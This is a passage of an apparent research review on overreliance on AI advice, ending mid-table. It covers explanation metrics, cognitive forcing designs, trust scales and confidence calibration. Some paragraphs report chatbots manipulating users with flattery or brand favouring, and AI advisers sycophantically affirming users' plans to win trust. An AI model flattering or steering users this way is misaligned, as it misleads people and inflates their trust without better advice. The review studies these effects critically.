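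Other studies have compared automatic scores with people's opinions. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) examined ten systems from a public leaderboard. The systems answered questions and selected supporting sentences from Wikipedia, which the leaderboard scored by their overlap with a list that people had drawn up. These scores correlated poorly with users' ratings of quality and became less informative the more developers used them, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also found only weak agreement between automatic scores and people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have altered a model's output. Combining several scores did not reliably improve the agreement.

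The food experiments showed, though, that ratings are a doubtful standard. An automatic score that disagrees with ratings might be a better or worse guide to decisions, and we can't tell which from either study.

A more basic reason to doubt these scores as measures of overreliance is that they describe the explanation, whereas overreliance depends on what a person does after reading it. Many of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's workings. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer can still persuade people or distract them from the case they are judging. The clear regression in the apartment study is about as faithful as an explanation can be, since it shows the entire calculation, yet people who saw it corrected the model's large mistakes less than people who did not.

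### Language models as explainers and as stand-ins for people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a variation of the question. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second was whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations came from GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems.

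Experiments on decisions are less encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that explanations seemed to raise reliance without improving average accuracy. People who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones.

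Judging by the prediction results alone, a developer would add explanations, but the decision results would give them reason to hesitate. This contrast is only suggestive, because the experiments used different questions and different people.

Some researchers have replaced the human predictors with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these simulators could predict outputs largely without using the explanations. Given only a description of the task and the category names, a simulator matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs on several datasets. Always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%, so the simulator was reproducing many of the classifier's mistakes without an explanation. When the researchers hid the category names, simulators scored highest with a sham explanation that only revealed those names.

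Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They had 14 models take the place of participants in five earlier human studies, and tested only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They show that a model is certain to rank two explanations in the right order if the difference between its errors on them is smaller than the true gap between them, which is hard to guarantee when the gap is small. When they repeated a study in which 70 healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but only five did so clearly.

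Kenny and colleagues also propose judging explanations by practical outcomes instead of proxies. For reliance, they choose the joint performance of the person and the AI, such as their accuracy. As in the food experiments, joint performance can rise simply because people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right.

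## The meal-substitution experiment: less overreliance and less favourable ratings

If predicting an AI's answer makes people study it more closely, a designer could try to bring some of that attention into the real decision. Many diagnostic errors in medicine come from jumping to a conclusion rather than from ignorance, so hospitals have tried checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that require doctors to exclude an alternative first. These are cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people think before they settle on an answer. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested three of them in an AI adviser with 199 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants also rated the designs, so we can see whether they gave better ratings to the ones that worked.

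### Replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate

Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate (the detection half of the task) and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and make both choices correctly about 1% of the time.

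The researchers ranked substitutes with a formula that combined flavour similarity to the original ingredient with the percentage of carbohydrate saved. They measured similarity by dividing the number of flavour molecules the two ingredients share by the number found in either. Only the top-ranked substitute counted as correct.

The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four substitutes for the one highest in carbohydrate, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For three of every twelve meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. For example, if it missed the rice in a meal of rice, salmon and broccoli, it would suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared its list with the photograph could see that the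 rice was missing.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. The forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation but put something in the way:

- People had to click a button to see the advice.
- People followed a decide-first protocol, which researchers also use to measure reliance.
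- People waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. The researchers expected them to form their own answer in the meantime.

None of these designs required participants to justify a decision, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment as one that made users consider why the AI might be wrong. Some participants worked without AI. Each participant tried two set-ups, with twelve scored meals in each, and rated each set-up afterwards.

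### More errors caught, but no gain overall

The table gives the averages for the two ordinary designs together and the three forcing designs together.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accepted its wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
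| All meals: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: whole replacement correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in detection from 64% to 48%. Each person saw three wrong suggestions per design, so the average participant accepted about 1.4 of them instead of 1.9. The share choosing a different wrong ingredient hardly changed, so those who stopped following the wrong suggestions mostly chose the right ingredient.

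When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations found the right ingredient in only 8% of meals, slightly below chance. People without AI found it in 49% of the same meals. The harm from wrong advice is clearer here than in the food-fat experiments, where unaided people did no better than chance. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of them.

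Across all twelve meals, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in either their detection scores or their scores for the whole replacement (0.35 and 0.33). The AI was right on nine of the meals, and on those, people with forcing designs did slightly worse. Going by the printed averages, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people with ordinary explanations. This 5-point loss on nine meals nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the other three.

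Forcing seems to have made people somewhat more selective about when they relied on the AI, as appropriate reliance requires, and not only less likely to use it. A rough check using the averages supports this. If people had ignored the AI on a random share of meals and answered those as unaided people did, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of meals to raise correct detection from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong. Their score when the AI was right would then have fallen from 72% to about 57%, but it fell only to 67%.

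The reduction in overreliance still came with some good advice being rejected, and the same tradeoff appears elsewhere. Kokje's *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested showing advice only when people asked for it or only when the AI disagreed with their answer. It concludes that delayed, selective advice can reduce overreliance but also leads people to disregard correct advice more often.

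Whether forcing reduced overreliance also depends on the decision measured. For the whole replacement, people accepted the AI's wrong answer 30% of the time with ordinary explanations and 26% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. This may be because the AI offered four substitutes. Someone who wrongly removed the broccoli but then chose the second substitute on the list had followed the AI's mistake, but was presumably counted as making their own error. Detection, the choice of which ingredient to remove, is a cleaner test because that is where the AI went wrong.

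Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. This is weak evidence that the designs work equally well, because only about 44 people used each one and each person saw only three errors. The designs may also work for different reasons. A person who never clicks the button doesn't see the advice and so can't be swayed by it, whereas a person who has waited 30 seconds sees all of it.

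### Choosing a design by its ratings

A product team that compared only the ratings would have shipped one of the ordinary designs, which scored better on trust, willingness to use the system and simplicity. Its users would then have accepted about 16 more of every 100 wrong ingredients than they would have with a forcing design. The differences in trust and willingness to use were not significant, but a team that took this into account would still have chosen an ordinary design because it was rated simpler.

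The team would have lost no overall accuracy by this choice, but it would have been a mistake if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more harm than rejecting a right one. Collecting more survey responses would not have revealed the mistake. The ratings were a better guide to whether people should have the AI at all. Participants liked working without it least and were also least accurate without it, except in cases where the AI was wrong.

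The paper's abstract goes further and states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The averages only partly support this. Forcing and ordinary designs differed significantly only in their ratings for complexity, and people found the task almost exactly as difficult with either.

The remaining evidence is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to perform worse. In ingredient detection, higher trust also correlated with more overreliance, but not significantly with accepting correct ingredients. For the whole replacement, trust did not correlate significantly with reliance on either right or wrong advice.

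Noticing the AI's errors could have caused both the low trust and the low overreliance, so these correlations don't show that low trust protects people. Participants gave their ratings after finishing a set of meals. By then, those who had caught the AI missing the rice had a good reason to trust it less. A simple correlation also mixes differences between designs, which a team choosing a design needs to know about, with differences between people who used the same design.

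Designers should care about ratings because users who dislike a safeguard may switch it off and lose its protection. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos worry that people will resist systems that force them to think.

### People who enjoy thinking, and people who don't

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. The researchers measured it with four questions and split participants at the median, because they suspected forcing would mainly help people already inclined to think.

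With ordinary explanations, the high scorers accepted 77% of the AI's wrong ingredients and the low scorers 50%. But the low scorers chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for the high scorers, and both groups were right in fewer than one case in ten. The overreliance rate alone would have wrongly suggested that the low scorers were more cautious and coping better.

Cognitive forcing lowered overreliance to 57% among high scorers and 37% among low scorers, but only the drop among high scorers was significant. It raised correct detection by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct replacements rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos conclude that forcing benefits high scorers more and could widen the gap between the two groups.

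This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. It relies largely on a result being significant in one group and not in the other, which doesn't show that the groups differ. For the whole replacement, where the contrast is starkest, the gap between the two groups' improvements is about one and a half times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the rounded figures, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

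Other studies leave the role of need for cognition unclear. In the maze experiments described earlier, Vasconcelos and colleagues expected it to change how much explanations helped in the hardest mazes, but found no such effect. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in need for cognition who judged loan applications with an AI's help.

High scorers trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89) and were less willing to use them (3.44 against 3.75). Both differences were significant. Low scorers gave the two kinds of design the same trust rating, 3.93, and if anything preferred forcing. The lower ratings therefore came from the group that had gained at least as much from forcing as low scorers had. The researchers see an opportunity in this, because people who dislike effort might need stricter forcing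 and seem not to mind it.

### Making advice easier to check or harder to accept

The meal experiment starts from the idea that people avoid thinking about AI advice unless something compels them. Vasconcelos and colleagues disagree. Their cost-benefit account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right, can be simplified to one line. People check the AI's answer when

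**chance the AI is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking − effort of accepting**

A designer can change any of these terms. In the maze study that found less overreliance with higher pay, the bonus for a correct answer was either 1 cent or 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching every error adds an average of 0.2 cents per maze with the 1-cent bonus and 10 cents with the 50-cent bonus.

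Other studies in the series varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answers. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI explained its choice by giving a route. When it was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Some people saw the route drawn on the maze, while others got a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions, which were no better than having no explanation. In another version, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. The group was small, but the result is evidence against the idea that people won't look at explanations.

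Forcing fits the account because it reduces the time and effort people save by accepting the AI's advice. A 30-second wait removes much of the time saved, and people who have worked out their own answer have already done the work that blind acceptance lets them skip. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this explanation, but elsewhere in the same paper they suggest that forcing works by making the task itself harder. The second explanation is less convincing, because their own participants accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones when they saw only the AI's answer, and people in the meal experiment did not find the task harder with forcing.

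The cost-benefit account also helps explain the conflict between ratings and performance. Users have reason to dislike a design that reduces overreliance by making acceptance more laborious, but reason to like one that does so by making checking easier. In the last maze study, 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, which paid 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, which paid less. They would give up about 19 more credits for the drawn route, which protected them better from overreliance, than for the written directions.

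The meal experiment's conflict between reducing overreliance and getting favourable ratings does not necessarily apply to all remedies, and may have arisen because the remedies chosen added work. However, credits are a different measure from trust ratings, and the experiment did not ask people to choose between an easy explanation and a forced pause.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches more directly. Participants received an AI's solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one meant to force them to engage. One study asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network, and another asked 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

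A strict version of the forcing theory would predict the opposite result, because a full explanation leaves the reader with less to do. The cost-benefit account easily explains the result if the full explanations were quicker to check. People who scored high on need for cognition benefited more from explanations here, as they appeared to benefit more from forcing in the meal experiment.

The cost-benefit remedy is limited by the supply of explanations that are easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations, which real systems seldom provide. A line through a maze wall exposes an error at a glance, but no comparable explanation exists for a mistaken diagnosis. The ingredient lists in the meal experiment were fairly easy to check against the photograph, yet people with ordinary explanations still accepted most of the errors.

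### Is it enough to interrupt people?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, wrote in a blog post that she was somewhat disappointed by findings of this kind, because if interrupting people is enough to solve the problem, it seems less interesting than researchers had supposed. She calls this reaction unfair, since the decisions matter and the effects may be large, but she has two more serious doubts. The first is that people are thoughtless for different reasons, and a story about a small nudge with a big effect obscures those differences. The second is that the harder cases may be those in which people do think but start from a mistaken belief.

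The meal experiment partly supports the second doubt. Forcing makes people pause, but it doesn't teach them which food contains the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people chose a different wrong ingredient about a quarter of the time, with or without forcing.

In a comment under the post, Hullman proposes using the effect of forcing as a baseline. It estimates how much people improve merely by paying attention, so researchers can test whether a cleverer explanation or warning achieves more. This comparison is useful because a new interface can otherwise get credit for an improvement that any interruption would have produced.

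*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group, which saw only the recommendations. The improvement could have come from the information in the traffic light, or from having something on the screen that made doctors recheck the recommendations. A third group shown an uninformative prompt would have distinguished between these explanations.

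*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning with and without forcing, which here meant having to write a response to the warning. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand, to steer their choices. People without protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those warned at the moment of manipulation and 63.0% for those who also had to write a response. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but the results give no reason to think that forcing helped.

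Cognitive forcing may also work less well for writing than for choosing from a list. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a source document and then wrote a reply. Those who had to draft their own reply first took less from the AI's version, but this did not offset the harm from its fabrications. The paper recommends using cognitive forcing only when the AI's confidence is not high.

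Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had already proposed something similar to address the unpopularity of forcing. Their system would interrupt only in the small share of cases where it predicts a large benefit, considering both the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also identifies need for cognition as a trait that matters when adapting support to individuals. Relying only on the AI's uncertainty to trigger interruptions is risky, because the system would never interrupt when the AI is confidently wrong. A system could use the person's reported trust instead, provided that people who report high trust are also the ones who accept wrong advice.

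## Trust questionnaires compared with what people do

A trust questionnaire can identify the people who accept wrong advice only if it measures trust and if people who trust more also accept more wrong advice. AI researchers often don't check the first condition. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) reviewed experiments with AI systems and noted that researchers often write their own questions. Some ask only one, in essence "Did you trust our system?" When two studies ask different questions, readers can't tell whether their results differ because of the systems or the wording.

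### Building and checking a trust scale

A trust scale is a set of statements that people rate, and the ratings are usually averaged. AI researchers most often use one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed for automated systems in 2000. They started with words that people associate with trust, sorted them statistically into 12 groups, and based 12 statements on those groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 ratings.

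A trust scale is valid if it measures trust, and psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that it does. The same person should give similar ratings to statements meant to measure the same thing. That consistency alone proves little, because 12 ways of asking whether someone likes a system would also get consistent answers. Scores should be higher for a system that deserves trust than for one that doesn't. If researchers want to use the scores instead of observing decisions, the scores must also predict decisions.

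Changing a scale can make it invalid, yet by one estimate more than half of publications reword established trust scales, and few check the altered version. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, therefore tested the Jian scale on 1,485 American adults, changing only "system" to "AI". Each person watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

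### Trust and distrust as separate factors

A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from answers that vary together. If all 12 statements measured one factor, a person's rating of "I am confident in the AI" would predict their ratings of "The AI is dependable" and "I am wary of the AI" about equally well, with higher confidence predicting lower wariness. If trust and distrust are separate factors, the confidence rating should predict the dependability rating well and the wariness rating less well.

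Researchers can compare these possibilities with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which statements belong to which factor, calculate the correlations this arrangement implies, and measure how far the real correlations differ. On one common measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, Scharowski and colleagues got 0.157 with one factor and 0.103 with two. The two-factor version also met two other standard criteria that the one-factor version failed. Two factors describe the answers clearly better than one, though not well by every standard.

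Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposites because the ratings in their own data had a correlation of about −0.95. In the video study, the correlation was −0.70, much of it because the videos pushed trust and distrust in opposite directions. Among people who saw systems of the same quality, it was nearer −0.5, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

A single average can hide large differences between users. Suppose someone new to a chatbot has no strong feelings about it and rates every statement 2. Someone else uses it happily for poems but has caught it inventing scientific references, and rates every statement 6. After the reversal, their scores are 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the middle of the scale. The second person probably checks the references, and the first may not know that they need checking. Scharowski and colleagues consider the second person's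 combination of high trust and high distrust the best state, provided each is directed at the right task.

Visser and colleagues also think the distinction between low trust and distrust could matter for overreliance. Lower trust would lead people to reject more advice of every kind, whereas avoiding overreliance requires noticing reasons to doubt a particular answer, an alertness they associate with distrust. The idea is plausible, but a general distrust score doesn't measure whether someone doubts the answers that are wrong. Scharowski and colleagues leave the question of whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does to future research.

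The wording could also have produced the two factors. All the trust statements are favourable to the AI and all the distrust statements are unfavourable, and people often answer negative statements differently, or misread them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but they see evidence that trust and distrust really differ in how the two scores relate to emotions. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive emotions and distrust only −0.17, while distrust was more closely related to negative emotions than trust was. But the emotion questionnaire also consists of pleasant and unpleasant words, so a habit of answering favourable and unfavourable items differently could produce the same pattern.

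The scale did respond strongly to how well the systems behaved:

| Video | Trust (1 to 7) | Distrust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot with absurd answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car driving safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car apparently ignoring a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

A trust scale should be able to detect differences this large. Someone choosing between real products needs a scale that can distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90%, and the videos didn't test that. Participants also didn't use the AI or receive advice from it. The validation therefore supports scoring trust and distrust separately, but it provides no evidence that either score predicts behaviour.

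### Ratings that rise when reliance does not

Some experiments changed an AI system and measured both reported trust and reliance. Visser and colleagues tabulate the outcomes of the papers in their survey, and 11 of them have results for both measures. The two results agree in five papers, with both measures rising in four and neither changing in one. In three others, reported trust rose but behaviour did not change. The remaining three had a mixed result for at least one measure.

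Reported trust rose in eight of the 11 papers, but reliance clearly rose in only four of those eight. A developer who saw trust ratings rise would therefore have had roughly an even chance of finding that people also relied on the system more. No paper found a clear change in reliance without some change in ratings.

Whether trust ratings and behavior rise together may depend on what a study varies. Three of the four papers in which both rose had varied the AI's accuracy, and a more accurate AI gives people good reason both to trust it more and to follow it more. Kulms and Kopp, who found a rise in ratings alone, had varied how human the AI seemed. Seeming more human could plausibly improve what people say about a system without affecting whether they take its advice. But the pattern isn't consistent, because another paper in which only ratings rose had varied the AI's accuracy.

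This tally gives every paper the same weight, and a finding of "no effect" may only mean the study was small. It also counts reliance of any kind, not just overreliance.

### Do trusting people rely more?

A researcher might instead compare people who use the same system. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used an automated system or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. At that correlation, about 55 of every 100 people in the more trusting half would also be in the half that relied more on the system, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

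The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes came from tiny groups of 18 and 6 people, respectively. The two largest samples, of 360 people each, gave 0.30 and 0.09. Most of the systems were alarms, detection aids and other automation, not the kind of AI advisers people use now. The low average is still good evidence against using either trust or reliance as a stand-in for the other, as Patton found many researchers do.

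A published version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reaches the same conclusion and adds a comparison between systems. More reliable automation increased both trust and use, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as use, so a developer who judges an improvement by trust ratings will tend to overestimate how much behaviour has changed. This is compatible with a low correlation between trust and use across people, because everyone may trust and use a better alarm more even if those who trust it most are not those who use it most.

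Two other findings are related but do not answer the same question. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.194 between trust and how explainable a system is, but this does not measure the link between trust and reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that people's general inclination to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. The paper instead has people rate their trust after every decision.

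*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI fact-checker, found a stronger relationship. The study gave 208 people eight claims, each with the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open. Two groups also received written explanations, while a third received a restatement of the verdict and certainty instead. The AI was wrong about half the claims. Participants could use its verdict or choose to do more research, and they used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

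Participants rated their trust at the end, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they used the AI's verdict. By the same arithmetic as before, about 64 of every 100 people in the more trusting half would be in the half that relied more. This correlation is useful for describing a group but too weak to predict how much an individual will rely on the AI. People who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more (0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). These last two correlations compare one self-report with another, because participants indicated which information they had based each decision on.

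The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These can't be reconciled with an overall correlation of 0.425, since the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or reliance. They average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may well belong to that analysis. The overall figure of 0.425 fits the rest of the paper, but it remains somewhat uncertain until somebody checks the data.

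Even if the result is correct, it combines reliance on right and wrong verdicts, which the meal-substitution experiment separated. People also rated their trust after deciding, as in that experiment, so noticing the AI's mistakes could have lowered both their trust and their reliance.

Trust may be more closely related to checking than to overall agreement with the AI. Across the few automation studies that tracked where people looked, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people with more trust tended to look less often or for less time. The correlation between trust and the use of evidence in the fact-checking study was similar, at −0.29. Patton's samples were very small, but the similar results are interesting because people who don't check an answer will usually miss its errors. Researchers would still need to show that the people who trusted more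 and checked less also accepted more wrong answers.

### More trust in the AI adviser, but no change in donations

In one experiment, people trusted an AI adviser much more than a human one but did not act differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide alone. The prize was real, so choosing to donate could cost them money.

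On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the human advisers' at 4.35, a large difference by the standards of psychology. They also found the AI more rational and its advice more convincing. Yet people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 when they decided alone, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have expected the AI to have much more influence than the human advisers.

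Trust may still have affected behaviour. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who closely followed either would have given about the same. To test whether greater trust leads to greater compliance, the researchers would have needed advisers who recommended different amounts. Average donations could also hide people who changed their minds in opposite directions.

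The evidence that advice made no difference is fairly weak. For the comparison between talking to the AI and deciding alone, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Since there is no correct donation, the experiment measures influence but not overreliance. It does show that ratings can differ greatly without a detectable difference in decisions, even when money is at stake.

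The AI's higher ratings had some basis. It wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. But people may also rate an adviser more highly because it agrees with them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports experiments first released in 2025 in which people trusted a sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, although talking to it made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Maier and colleagues criticise a separate part of that work, which compared AI answers with human ones, because the human answers came mostly from Reddit, where people expect argument. When they compared AI and human advisers in the same kind of chat, they still found that 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what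 the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the humans. People who saw more agreement also rated their adviser as more trustworthy, but this link was weak for the AI (a correlation of 0.22).

If agreeing with users raises an adviser's trust scores without improving its advice, the scores measure something other than whether the adviser deserves trust. The videos used to validate the Jian scale could not reveal this problem because their untrustworthy systems were incompetent rather than flattering. A stricter validation would include a system that gives poor advice while praising the user for asking.

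### Why researchers should still ask

Records of behaviour are incomplete too. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who accepts it without reading it. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study that measures only reliance hasn't measured trust, because trust is an attitude. People may follow advice they don't trust because they are short of time or don't want responsibility for the decision, and a designer would need to respond differently to each reason.

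Questionnaires can also ask whether people would use a system at all. Most experiments can't measure this because the advice is already on the screen, so participants never decide whether to open the program, pay for it or come back the next day. Stated willingness gives some information about these choices, though it predicts them imperfectly.

In the fact-checking study, participants' own accounts helped explain their behavior. Warren and colleagues had removed source names from the evidence documents so that familiar names wouldn't influence anyone. Participants' written comments showed that some tried to judge the sources' reliability anyway, and took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A log of clicks would have recorded that these people opened the documents, but not that they were looking for numbers or checking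 out of distrust.

Comments also helped Warren and colleagues improve the experiment before it began. In the first version, participants had to decide whether each claim was true or false. A few people who tried it while thinking aloud concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI, which they didn't need for the task. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether participants would use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The original version could have led them to mistake correct answers for good judgement about the AI.

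People can be wrong about their own reasons, and Visser and colleagues note that some find it hard to reflect on their attitude to a system. They recommend measuring both trust and behaviour to see where the two diverge. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers who use the Jian scale to average the ratings for the trust and distrust statements separately, without reversing any, and to check that the scale works in each new setting. If a study is too small for this check, they suggest publishing the individual answers so that others can pool them.

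## Asking people how confident they are in their own answer

Whether someone takes an AI's advice depends partly on how much they trust the AI and partly on how sure they are of their own answer. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat self-reported confidence as something to correct. They reason that someone who is wrong but 95% sure will probably dismiss the AI's correct answer (underreliance), while someone who is right but only 55% sure may give in when the AI disagrees (overreliance).

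If so, asking people how confident they are could show who is likely to misuse advice, and teaching them to judge themselves better could prevent that misuse. Ma and colleagues tested these two ideas in separate studies.

### Measuring how well confidence matches accuracy

A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. Ma and colleagues use a common measure called expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving bigger groups more weight:

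**expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × gap between average confidence and share correct)**

Suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and gets six right in each set. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first set and zero for the second. Each set is half of the total, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

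A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a person's confidence helps them spot mistakes. Someone who states 75% confidence in all 20 answers and gets 15 right has a calibration error of zero, but their confidence doesn't show which five are wrong. Luck also affects the error when there are few answers. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers with 60% confidence will usually get between four and eight right, but their calibration error will be zero only if they get exactly six right.

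In the first study, 94 people read profiles that listed a person's age, education, occupation and five other attributes, and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right in 15 of the 20 cases. People with a larger calibration error had higher rates of both underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and overreliance (0.34).

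These correlations are stronger than the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and reliance, but they may largely reflect skill. People who are bad at guessing incomes will give more wrong final answers both when the AI is right, which counts as underreliance, and when it is wrong, which counts as overreliance. At any given level of confidence above 50%, they will usually have a larger calibration error too. Ma and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't show that poor calibration causes poor reliance.

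### Three exercises for correcting confidence

The second study did not use AI. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 241 people to one of three exercises or to a control group, and had them judge 20 incomes. The table compares each exercise with the control group.

| Exercise | What people did | Calibration | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the opposite (57 people) | Before stating their confidence, named features of the profile that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Better | More demanding and complex |
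| Betting (67 people) | Before stating their confidence, bet up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth $1 | No significant difference | No worse |
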